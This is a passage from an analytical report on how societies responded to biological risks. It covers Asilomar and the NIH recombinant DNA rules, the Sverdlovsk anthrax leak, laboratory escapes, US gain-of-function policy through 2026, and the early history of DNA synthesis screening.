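The second Asilomar conference had to decide whether to end the pause. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, including 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 journalists. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists, and few knew much about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who knew the subject, asked members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience.

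The discussion was heated. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause lifted without the detailed restrictions the panel proposed. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted stricter conditions for work with animal viruses than the rest of his working group did. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, promoted using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory, and this idea did the most to break the deadlock. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers alarmed the participants by explaining who might be liable for an accident.

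The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the participants approved it by a show of hands on the last morning. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Stanley Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work resume, with four levels of containment matched to four levels of estimated risk. It recommended deferring some experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. It also recommended that the rules start strict and change as people learned more, and acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove smaller than feared.

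The day after the conference, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### The 1976 guidelines

In June 1976, NIH replaced the interim rules with its own guidelines, which it described as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). The guidelines assigned each permitted type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and also assigned work with *E. coli* a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK refers to *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain.

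| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Added precautions, chiefly safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inwards throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, inside an isolated facility |
| EK1 | Standard K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | Weakened K-12, with no more than one in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory |
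| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals have confirmed |

A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion *E. coli*. If someone spilled that much of an EK2 strain, about ten bacteria would survive. A spill of ten litres would leave about 100,000. If physical precautions stopped all but one in 1,000 bacteria from getting out, and the two barriers failed independently, about 100 bacteria from the larger spill would get out and survive. NIH therefore asked for both biological and physical containment, and it limited cultures of bacteria known to make harmful products to ten litres.

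The NIH guidelines banned some experiments outright. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, lists work with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, and any deliberate release of an organism containing recombinant DNA. She also describes a remaining worry that *E. coli* K-12, which does not normally settle in the gut but survives passage through it, might pass a plasmid to hardier bacteria living there. But the plasmids that NIH allowed could not transfer themselves, and the available data suggested that such a transfer would be very rare.

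The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so they bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but companies could still ignore them.

### Cambridge and Congress

Public controversy grew after the scientists had agreed on what to do. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board investigated. Its seven members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed the next month. Several other towns,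 as well as New York State and Maryland, also made the guidelines compulsory.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses appeared at hearings, but lawmakers disagreed about the details and no bill reached the floor of either house. NIH eventually set up a voluntary scheme for industry instead, and Talbot reports that 51 companies had registered their safety committees with it by 1983.

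### Testing the danger

By the time Congress took up the issue, experts were becoming less worried. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of K-12. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. One reason was that researchers had already tried to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes from disease-causing bacteria, and had not produced a full pathogen. A working group at Asilomar had made similar calculations, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on them.

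The Falmouth consensus was inferred from what people knew about the bacterium. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, led a direct test of Pollack's fear. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. Their team put polyoma DNA into weakened K-12, gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection, and checked the animals' blood for antibodies, which would reveal even a mild infection. The bacteria did not infect the mice.

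The team also reported some less comforting results in 1979. When the researchers injected material in which two copies of the viral DNA lay end to end, some mice became infected, although the ordinary virus was far more infectious. Most experts were reassured, because even a virus so well suited to mice had gained no easy new route into them. Critics replied that the experiments had shown such a route could exist. They also pointed to evidence that supposedly disabled strains survived better than expected.

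The historian Susan Wright went further and charged that officials had designed the tests to reassure the public. Drawing on her account, Grist reports that some planners thought tests with known pathogens would make more scientific sense but avoided them for political reasons. One of them said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours. The planners' remarks are a good reason not to base the case for safety on these tests alone.

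NIH issued the first major revision of its guidelines in December 1978, lowering containment levels and exempting the experiments it thought least hazardous. In September 1979 its advisory committee voted for a broad exemption for work with E. coli K-12, and more relaxations followed.

The safety record after the rules were relaxed is better evidence than the mouse experiments. The lack of accidents under strict containment proved little, because the containment could have explained it. Thousands of laboratories then did the same experiments with much weaker precautions, and by 1983 they had made millions of recombinant clones without anyone demonstrating an actual hazard. This record supports the decision to relax the rules for ordinary experiments with K-12, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the experiments with toxins and dangerous pathogens that remained under tight control.

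### How the danger became salient

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning | 1971 | Pollack telephones Berg |
| Salience | 1974 | The Berg letter and the voluntary pause |
| First serious harm | None | No known case from this research |
| First binding rule | 1976 | The NIH guidelines |

The first binding rule arguably dates to February 1975, when the NIH committee adopted the interim rules. The risks became salient within three years and without an accident, whereas those of antibiotic resistance took 23 years.

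The response was fast partly because of who gave the warning. The scientists who gave it were among the leading researchers in a small field, and they were asking to delay their own experiments, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders or rivals. They also objected to particular experiments that their colleagues were about to do. Fleming's warning about penicillin, by contrast, concerned the habits of millions of patients and doctors, and postponing a few experiments would not have addressed it.

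The contaminated polio vaccine probably encouraged restraint too. It had done no detectable harm, but it had shown that a laboratory virus could reach millions of people before anyone noticed, and the contaminant was the virus Berg planned to use. Then the discovery of an enzyme that leaves sticky ends on the DNA it cuts made this kind of experiment possible in any competent laboratory.

Once the danger was salient, NIH could respond quickly because it funded the great majority of the research and could set conditions for its grants without a new law. Scientists also had a motive to cooperate, since many feared that if they could not agree on rules themselves, legislators would write worse ones.

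### Was the caution justified?

Grace (2015) studied Asilomar, which admirers regard as a model of foresight, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Her case study, *The Asilomar Conference*, found that participants relied largely on intuition and speculative scenarios, such as what might happen if a gut bacterium gained the ability to digest cellulose. There was also evidence against such dangers. Mutant organisms had usually turned out to be weak, and some biologists argued that a bacterium burdened with foreign DNA would lose out to its natural competitors. *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, published in The Harvard Crimson during the Cambridge dispute, added that only a tiny fraction of bacterial species can cause disease.

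Grace concludes that the feared dangers barely existed, but she leaves open whether scientists should have known this in 1975. She knows of no strong evidence that disaster was close, and no strong argument for safety that they clearly ought to have seen. Scientists still disagree about this. Someone who thought a disaster was unlikely could sensibly have supported the pause anyway, because an epidemic would do so much harm.

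By this report's definition, then, recombinant DNA was a false alarm, though the precautions held back research fairly little. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only certain experiments. The stricter rules of 1976 were a greater burden, because some researchers needed high-containment laboratories, which were scarce. Even so, researchers had engineered bacteria to make somatostatin, a mammalian hormone, by 1977, and insulin and growth hormone soon afterwards.

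The burden stayed low mainly because NIH could loosen the rules. From December 1978 anyone could propose a change. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a public meeting, the committee voted on it, and an official made the final decision. Revisions came about every three months. Collingridge's remedy for ignorance was to make decisions that are easy to correct, and the NIH rules were unusually easy to correct. If Congress had passed a statute at the height of the alarm in 1977, it might well have been harder to undo.

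The precautions may not have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and safety measures that halve the rate. The measures would prevent half the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but would delay the end by only about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation. She also notes that the weakened *E. coli* proved hardier than its designers had believed. She doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large area of research over a shared sense of moderate risk, since many badly wanted to continue and thought that science should be free of constraint.

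Her study found little sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers more than a few years away. The participants were dealing with experiments they could already do.

### Who set the agenda

Critics of Asilomar argue that scientists used it to keep control of their own field. The activist group Science for the People made this objection during the conference, in an open letter signed by several geneticists and molecular biologists. The signers said that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* later added that researchers whose careers depend on rapid discovery may weigh risks differently from people who gain nothing from it.

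J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, renewed the criticism in the journal *Science* in 2025. He argued that the scientists took charge of defining the problem as well as solving it, and so left weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. The organisers did exclude biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people, but lawyers spoke about liability and public policy, and one working group called for a treaty against military uses. Five Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building up a weapons programme that laboratory guidelines could not have affected.

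The criticism seems to me weaker on laboratory safety than it first appears, because the citizens of Cambridge, who had no careers at stake and heard from both sides, ended up with almost the same rules as NIH. It is much stronger on the choice of subject. A citizens' board asked only about containment will not address other risks, and neither Cambridge nor NIH was in a position to deal with weapons.

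About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with AI and the release of engineered organisms, and participants also discussed mirror life. They issued appeals and recommendations, but no single funder could turn those into rules the next day, as NIH had done in 1975.

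## Dangerous pathogens: harm that was hidden or could not be traced

The rules on recombinant DNA did not cover secret weapons research. They also left open whether scientists should make a pathogen more dangerous to study it, a question that returned in 2011.

Both kinds of research have caused serious harm or come under suspicion of it, but they are not good tests of the waiting strategy, because a government cannot learn from an accident that it doesn't know about or can't explain. The Soviet Union hid one laboratory accident for 13 years, and investigators still don't know whether another started the COVID-19 pandemic.

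### A ban based on purpose

In November 1969 President Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons and limited all further work to defence. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of such weapons in war, and the Convention extended the ban to their development, production and stockpiling.

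The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't prohibit any particular pathogen or technique. A government may keep anthrax bacteria for protective or other peaceful purposes, in amounts those purposes justify. The drafters had little choice, because developing a vaccine requires studying the disease. But *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* points out that vaccine research can look very much like weapons research. Soviet work on anthrax produced both vaccines and weapons. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes an institute that began work on a human vaccine in the 1930s and tested it successfully on more than two million farm animals.

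Whether the Convention bans an activity depends on the activity's purpose, but the Convention has no inspectors to find out what that purpose is. C.K. (2025), in *25 Years Later*, contrasts it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for verification. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. C.K. also cites a 1983 paper by the historian Susan Wright and the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who warned that the distinction between peaceful research and weapons work "could quietly disappear".

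The Soviet government signed the Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme, which continued covertly for decades, according to Infection Control Today. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s and disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections they had no easy way to learn otherwise.

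### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Posters warned residents not to eat uninspected meat. Officials seized and burned meat at checkpoints, police shot stray dogs, and fire brigades washed buildings and trees. After reports of an epidemic reached the Western press in 1980, Soviet journals said that people had caught the disease from infected animals, mostly by eating their meat.

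This story was believable because livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep south of the city had died of it that spring. American agencies blamed spores from a military microbiology facility in the city, but they could not prove it. In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States and presented figures for 96 cases, 79 of which they said were intestinal. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent years asking to send independent investigators, attended the meetings with several future members of his team. They found the Soviet account plausible but wanted more evidence.

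The false explanation may also have led to deaths in 1979. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the people in danger were those who had breathed the spores, but health teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households. At least 18 of the 66 people who died fell ill on 15 April or later, nearly two weeks after the release. Doctors who knew where the spores had gone might have treated some of them in time. Officials did offer vaccination to healthy adults in the worst-hit district from the middle of the month, which may have helped.

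### How investigators found the source

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the investigators worked from gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using to compensate families. They also interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, mainly to find out where each patient had been during the day in the first week of April.

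In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew. They placed 57 in a strip about 4 km long that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and three others lived in it. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes that began inside the strip on 2 April. Animals had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 km away. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along that line for most of 2 April, two days before the first people fell ill, and hardly ever during the rest of the month.

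Tainted meat would not have caused cases along the path of the wind. Meselson and his colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from the facility on 2 April, though they could not establish what the staff had been doing or what had gone wrong. Later accounts, summarised in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), report that workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, and that staff had complained about filters and about neglected maintenance before the accident.

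In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". But the head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee soon expressed doubt that the infection had come from the facility. Officials at the facility had told reporters that in 1979 they were developing a better vaccine, which the Convention would have allowed.

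*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* calls Sverdlovsk the only well documented accident in a state weapons programme since the Convention took effect, but says there were almost certainly others. Governments began negotiating a verification system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence, because a government that expects investigators to identify it has more to lose by cheating. The Soviet government could reasonably have expected to get away with cheating, and it did for 13 years.

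### Escapes from ordinary laboratories

Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory escapes between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to infections in the community and 29 led to deaths. An accident rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many escapes went unreported or how much laboratory work took place in those years.

The most widespread probable case is the influenza of 1977. An H1N1 virus appeared in north-east China that May, spread through the Soviet Union and then went round the world. Most infections were mild and in people under 21, who had never been exposed to such a virus. Influenza viruses normally change every year, but this one closely resembled strains from about 1950, so it had almost certainly been kept in a freezer since then. It may have escaped from a laboratory or come from a test of a vaccine whose virus was not weak enough. Chinese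 and Soviet virologists denied that there had been an accident. Western scientists mostly kept quiet to protect their cooperation with them during the Cold War, and the frozen-virus explanation became widely accepted only around 2009.

The laboratory SARS infections of 2003 and 2004 are much better documented. In the nine months after the natural epidemic of this coronavirus ended in July 2003, six laboratory workers caught the virus: one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. The worker in Singapore was a student who was studying a different virus and did not know that SARS had contaminated the samples. One of the infected students in Beijing passed the virus to her mother, who died, and to a nurse, who infected five more people. Chinese authorities quarantined hundreds of people, and the Beijing outbreak stopped at 11 known cases.

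One of the students in Beijing had apparently failed to inactivate a sample properly, and this contaminated a room where another student caught the disease. The two fell ill in February 2004, but the first joint report by WHO and China left them out. None of the students is known to have reported making an obvious mistake in a high-containment room. If the institute had disclosed the February infections at once, it might have found the fault before the fatal outbreak that spring.

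### The bird flu studies

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Scientists call research that gives an organism new abilities "gain-of-function" research. Much of it is harmless. The controversy is about work that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment.

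Experts had foreseen this problem. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven types of experiment that deserved special review because others might misuse the results. According to C.K., the committee's Fink Report led the government to create a biosecurity advisory board. But the board examined the ferret studies only after the experiments were over and the papers were ready to publish. It first asked the journals to omit details, then agreed in March 2012 to the publication of revised versions.

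In January 2012, influenza researchers declared a 60-day pause that ended up lasting a year. In March 2012, the US government issued its first policy on "dual-use" research, meaning research that could be used for harm as well as good. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government followed this with rules for H5N1 work in February 2013, a month after the researchers had resumed.

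Nobody had fallen ill when influenza researchers paused their work in 2012. They were responding to an argument about risk, as biologists had after the Berg letter of 1974. But Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause before most laboratories could do the experiments they feared, whereas the influenza researchers paused after two teams had succeeded. The influenza researchers also never agreed on whether anyone should do this work at all.

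### What the accidents of 2014 changed

In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, because a laboratory had not killed the bacteria before sending them on. In July it said that another of its laboratories had accidentally sent out H5N1 in a sample of a milder influenza virus. The same month, workers clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. No one became ill in any of these incidents.

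In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and cited the recent accidents as a reason. None of the accidents had involved gain-of-function research, but they mattered because they had happened at some of the country's most trusted laboratories and because critics already had a proposal. That July, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and other scientists had called for limits on experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens.

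Within four months, these warning events prompted a firmer response than three years of argument about the ferret studies had. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a review framework. Under the framework, a panel of officials would weigh the risks and benefits of any project likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen before the health department funded it. The department sent the panel only a handful of projects.

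### The case for the research, and the odds of an accident

Defenders of gain-of-function research argue that viruses already mutate in nature, where nothing contains them. They would rather learn in a laboratory whether H5N1 can adapt to spread among people, because that knowledge can help health officials recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would invest in safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research meant to "detect, prevent, and treat illness". Critics reply that safer methods can supply most of the same knowledge. The research is not known to have prevented or caused a pandemic.

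The disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely an accident is. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published the best-known estimate in 2014. Using American records, they estimated that a high-containment laboratory would have about two accidental infections per 1,000 years of operation. They assumed that between 5% and 60% of infections with a highly transmissible influenza virus would start a pandemic. Multiplying these figures gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. If 20 laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 2% and 18%.

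Fouchier objected that the infection rate came from laboratories of many kinds, working on many pathogens. His own staff were vaccinated, had antiviral drugs at hand and worked under stricter precautions. After adjusting for these differences, he calculated that the expected wait for a pandemic was billions of years.

That figure is hard to believe. It comes from multiplying many small probabilities, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and in Beijing they did not. One failure to inactivate the virus let it be moved from high containment to rooms where nobody was protected against it, so the later safeguards all failed together. The SARS record also provides a rough check on Lipsitch and Inglesby's assumption about spread. One of the six laboratory infections (about 17%) started a chain of transmission, but six cases are very few, SARS is not influenza, and quarantine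 broke the chain.

Their estimate has weaknesses too. It rests on a handful of infections, and the true rate would be higher if laboratories concealed accidents. Gryphon Scientific, the firm that assessed these risks for NIH during the funding pause, concluded that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would happen, so it mostly compared the risks of different experiments instead.

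### The origin of COVID-19

The first known cluster of COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. The city had a market that sold live wild animals and two major centres of coronavirus research. Investigators found traces of the virus at the market, including at stalls that sold wildlife. But as Dhawan and colleagues point out, either infected animals or infected people could have left them. Nobody has identified an animal that carried the virus from bats to people, and some early patients had no known link to the market.

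A joint WHO-China team judged in 2021 that a laboratory leak was the least likely explanation for the origin of COVID-19. CIDRAP's *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump* records that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not think the team had looked into that possibility thoroughly enough. He then appointed a new advisory group of 27 independent experts.

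The group reported in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence suggested the virus had jumped to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at its laboratories (WHO, 2025). Neither WHO nor the group had seen other governments' intelligence reports on the virus's origin, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Marietjie Venter, who chaired the group, said that the hypothesis of a laboratory accident "could not be investigated or excluded" (Shepparton News). She described the hypothesis that the virus was deliberately manipulated as largely unsupported (Health Policy Watch).

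In February 2026, 23 of the 27 original members restated this position in Nature's *COVID's origins*. Most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, which is a good reason to think it more likely. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because scientists can study viral genomes and market samples, while evidence of a laboratory accident would mostly be in records that the Chinese government controls. The missing market data might just as easily strengthen the case for an animal origin.

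Contagion makes the source of an outbreak harder to trace. The anthrax victims in Sverdlovsk had all breathed spores from one source, so investigators could still locate it 13 years later by mapping where the victims had been. People with COVID-19 usually caught it from other people, and within weeks a map of cases showed mainly where people had travelled and met. The pathogens that could do the most damage are contagious, so they are also among the hardest to trace.

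### From review to prohibition

The US government tightened its rules anyway. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the May 2024 policy to the pandemic and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The policy required special review for more experiments, though fewer than officials had proposed the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave it an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance, but that he regretted that the government would not tell the public more about risky projects.

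The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Lipsitch gave it cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts feared that its vague wording would cover valuable and fairly safe studies. They had some reason to worry, as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the government suspended about 40 projects in 2025 and that roughly half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease.

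The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the government took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) policy for stopping high-risk life sciences research, dated 20 July, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright, whereas earlier rules mostly required review. It also no longer relies on lists of pathogens, and covers research on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of making the agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society.

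Before applying for funding, scientists must decide whether their project might fall under the ban and certify their answer in writing. A single review body, independent of the funding agencies, examines the doubtful cases and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the certifications that a project raises no concern. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review system exists. One passage sets a 120-day deadline for the guidance, which fell in mid-November 2026, and another allows 180 days, which runs into January 2027.

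Nobody can yet tell how strict the ban will be, because it applies to research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and reasonable experts will disagree about what that phrase covers. Lipsitch thought implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

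| Year | American step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First policy on dual-use research | The argument over the ferret studies |
| 2014 | Pause in funding | Accidents at federal laboratories |
| 2017 | Review framework, and an end to the pause | Three years of deliberation |
| 2024 | Review of more experiments | COVID-19 and concern about Wuhan |
| 2025 | Suspension of funding | The same concern, under a new president |
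| 2026 | Ban on funding | The 2025 order |

C.K. argues that the present approach to biotechnology is "doomed to deliver results only in the wake of disaster". The events of 2012 are a modest exception, because scientists and officials acted on an argument alone. But the strictest measures came after accidents or the pandemic. Wolinetz (2024) described the same history more favorably in testimony to the US Senate, saying that American oversight has kept evolving as new threats emerged.

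### What people cannot learn without a cause

Once investigators know the cause of an outbreak, they can usually remove it. From the late 1930s to the early 1970s, vaccines that still contained live virus set off repeated outbreaks of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people. Manufacturers changed the vaccine strain in 1973, and major outbreaks among horses stopped for nearly 20 years. When foot-and-mouth disease appeared on English farms in 2007, the virus matched an old strain in use at the nearby Pirbright research site. Investigators found a damaged drain there, although the two organisations on the site still blamed each other. Farms have to report such diseases quickly, and countries risk trade bans if they delay, so these diseases are harder to conceal than human ones.

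COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts and has produced no comparable lesson. If the virus came from wildlife, governments should control the animal trade and probably sample more viruses in the wild. If it came from a laboratory, they should tighten containment and perhaps collect fewer viruses. Doing some of both is sensible, but opponents of each reform can say that the other explanation is correct.

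The same uncertainty lets people on both sides of the dispute over accident rates keep the estimates they had in 2019. Proof of a laboratory origin would all but refute an estimate of one pandemic in billions of years, even allowing for the differences between coronavirus and influenza research. It would not by itself show that gain-of-function work was to blame, because a researcher can also catch an unmodified virus. Proof of an animal origin would remove the most alarming evidence against laboratories, but it would not show that they are safe.

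The US government acted on suspicion, and it may have acted either too late or on a false alarm. If a laboratory accident started the pandemic, the ban came more than six years late. If the virus came from wildlife, the pandemic was no evidence against the suspended tuberculosis projects, and losing them was part of the harm done by the false alarm.

### The dates

| Date | Secret weapons research | Research that makes pathogens more dangerous |
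|---|---|---|
| First expert warning | 1960s: scientists campaign against biological weapons | 2004: the Fink Report |
| Salience | 1969: Nixon ends the American offensive programme | 2011: the US advisory board examines the ferret studies |
| First serious harm | 1979: Sverdlovsk | None proven |
| First binding rule | 1975: the Biological Weapons Convention | 2012: the US policy on dual-use research |

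The first column covers only weapons development in peacetime, so it leaves out the Japanese army's germ attacks on China before and during the Second World War. The second column could start earlier, since some would say the risk was already salient when the government created its biosecurity board in response to the Fink Report. The harm entry is blank because it counts only work that deliberately enhanced a pathogen. If it counted all laboratory research on dangerous pathogens, the entry would be the influenza of 1977 or the SARS death of 2004.

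In the weapons case, a binding rule came four years before the first known deaths, which is the order that critics of waiting want. The rule failed because nobody could check whether governments obeyed it, and the response lag, counted from 1969, was at least 23 years. For gain-of-function research, the lag has reached 15 years and is still growing. The 2026 ban covers only work that the US government pays for, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded research in the United States would take a new law.

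## DNA synthesis: two decades of demonstrations and voluntary rules

Biologists once needed a sample of an organism to work with its genes, but companies now make DNA to order. According to *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, someone with bad intentions used to have to find and steal a physical sample, which is usually well guarded, whereas a buyer now needs only a data file.

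Since 2002, scientists have repeatedly shown in published work that they can make working viruses from synthetic DNA. The best-known cases include poliovirus, the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox. No known attack has used synthetic DNA. Governments have responded mostly with voluntary guidance, and the first American rule with independent checks dates from November 2026.

### What the companies sell and how they screen it

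DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases, which biologists write as letters. A customer sends a company a string of letters and receives a vial of the matching DNA. Orders range from short strands, which laboratories use in routine tests, to whole genes of a thousand bases or more. Some manufacturers also sell benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms.

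Screening covers both the sequence ordered and the customer. Software compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, chiefly genes from dangerous pathogens and genes for toxins. If it finds a close match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or ask for more information. The company also confirms the customer's identity, looks for the name on government watch lists, and asks anyone who orders a sequence of concern what it is for. A university vaccine laboratory can usually buy a gene that someone without an institutional affiliation can't. In the United States, companies can report suspicious orders to the FBI.

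Governments concentrate on DNA synthesis because every design has to pass through it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls synthesis a control point, where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule regardless of how the sequence was designed. Tests have found gaps in screening.

### Cheaper and longer DNA

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that in 2006 most suppliers sold only short strands of DNA, and genes were a small part of the market. The genomes scientists could build grew steadily longer. In 2002 a team synthesised the poliovirus genome, which has about 7,500 bases. The 1918 influenza genome has about 13,500, and the horsepox genome, which another team completed by 2017, has 212,000.

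The horsepox project had about $100,000, so its DNA cost at most 47 cents a base. *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026) reports that some companies charged seven to nine cents by 2026. The comparison is rough because the later figure is for the cheapest offers, but it suggests that the price halved every three to four years.

The risk grew gradually, as more people could afford a large project and had the skill to finish it. A gene is as dangerous at $80 as it is at $470, and no year stands out as the one in which DNA became too risky to sell unchecked.

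### Three viruses made in public

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. It paralysed or killed mice. Virologists had known since 1981 that a DNA copy of the viral genome could give rise to the virus, so the result did not surprise them. But the experiment proved that a published sequence and DNA from a commercial supplier could replace a sample of the virus. Wimmer said he meant it as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

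No rule on the sale of DNA followed. The closest legal response was a December 2004 law that made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. Congress knew that synthesis was still very difficult and was legislating for a time when it might be easier. But it drafted the law badly, so the ban covers any virus that shares at least 85% of smallpox's gene sequence. That arguably includes the virus in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies feared that an ordinary order might implicate them in a felony. The government's own biosecurity board recommended repealing the law two years later.

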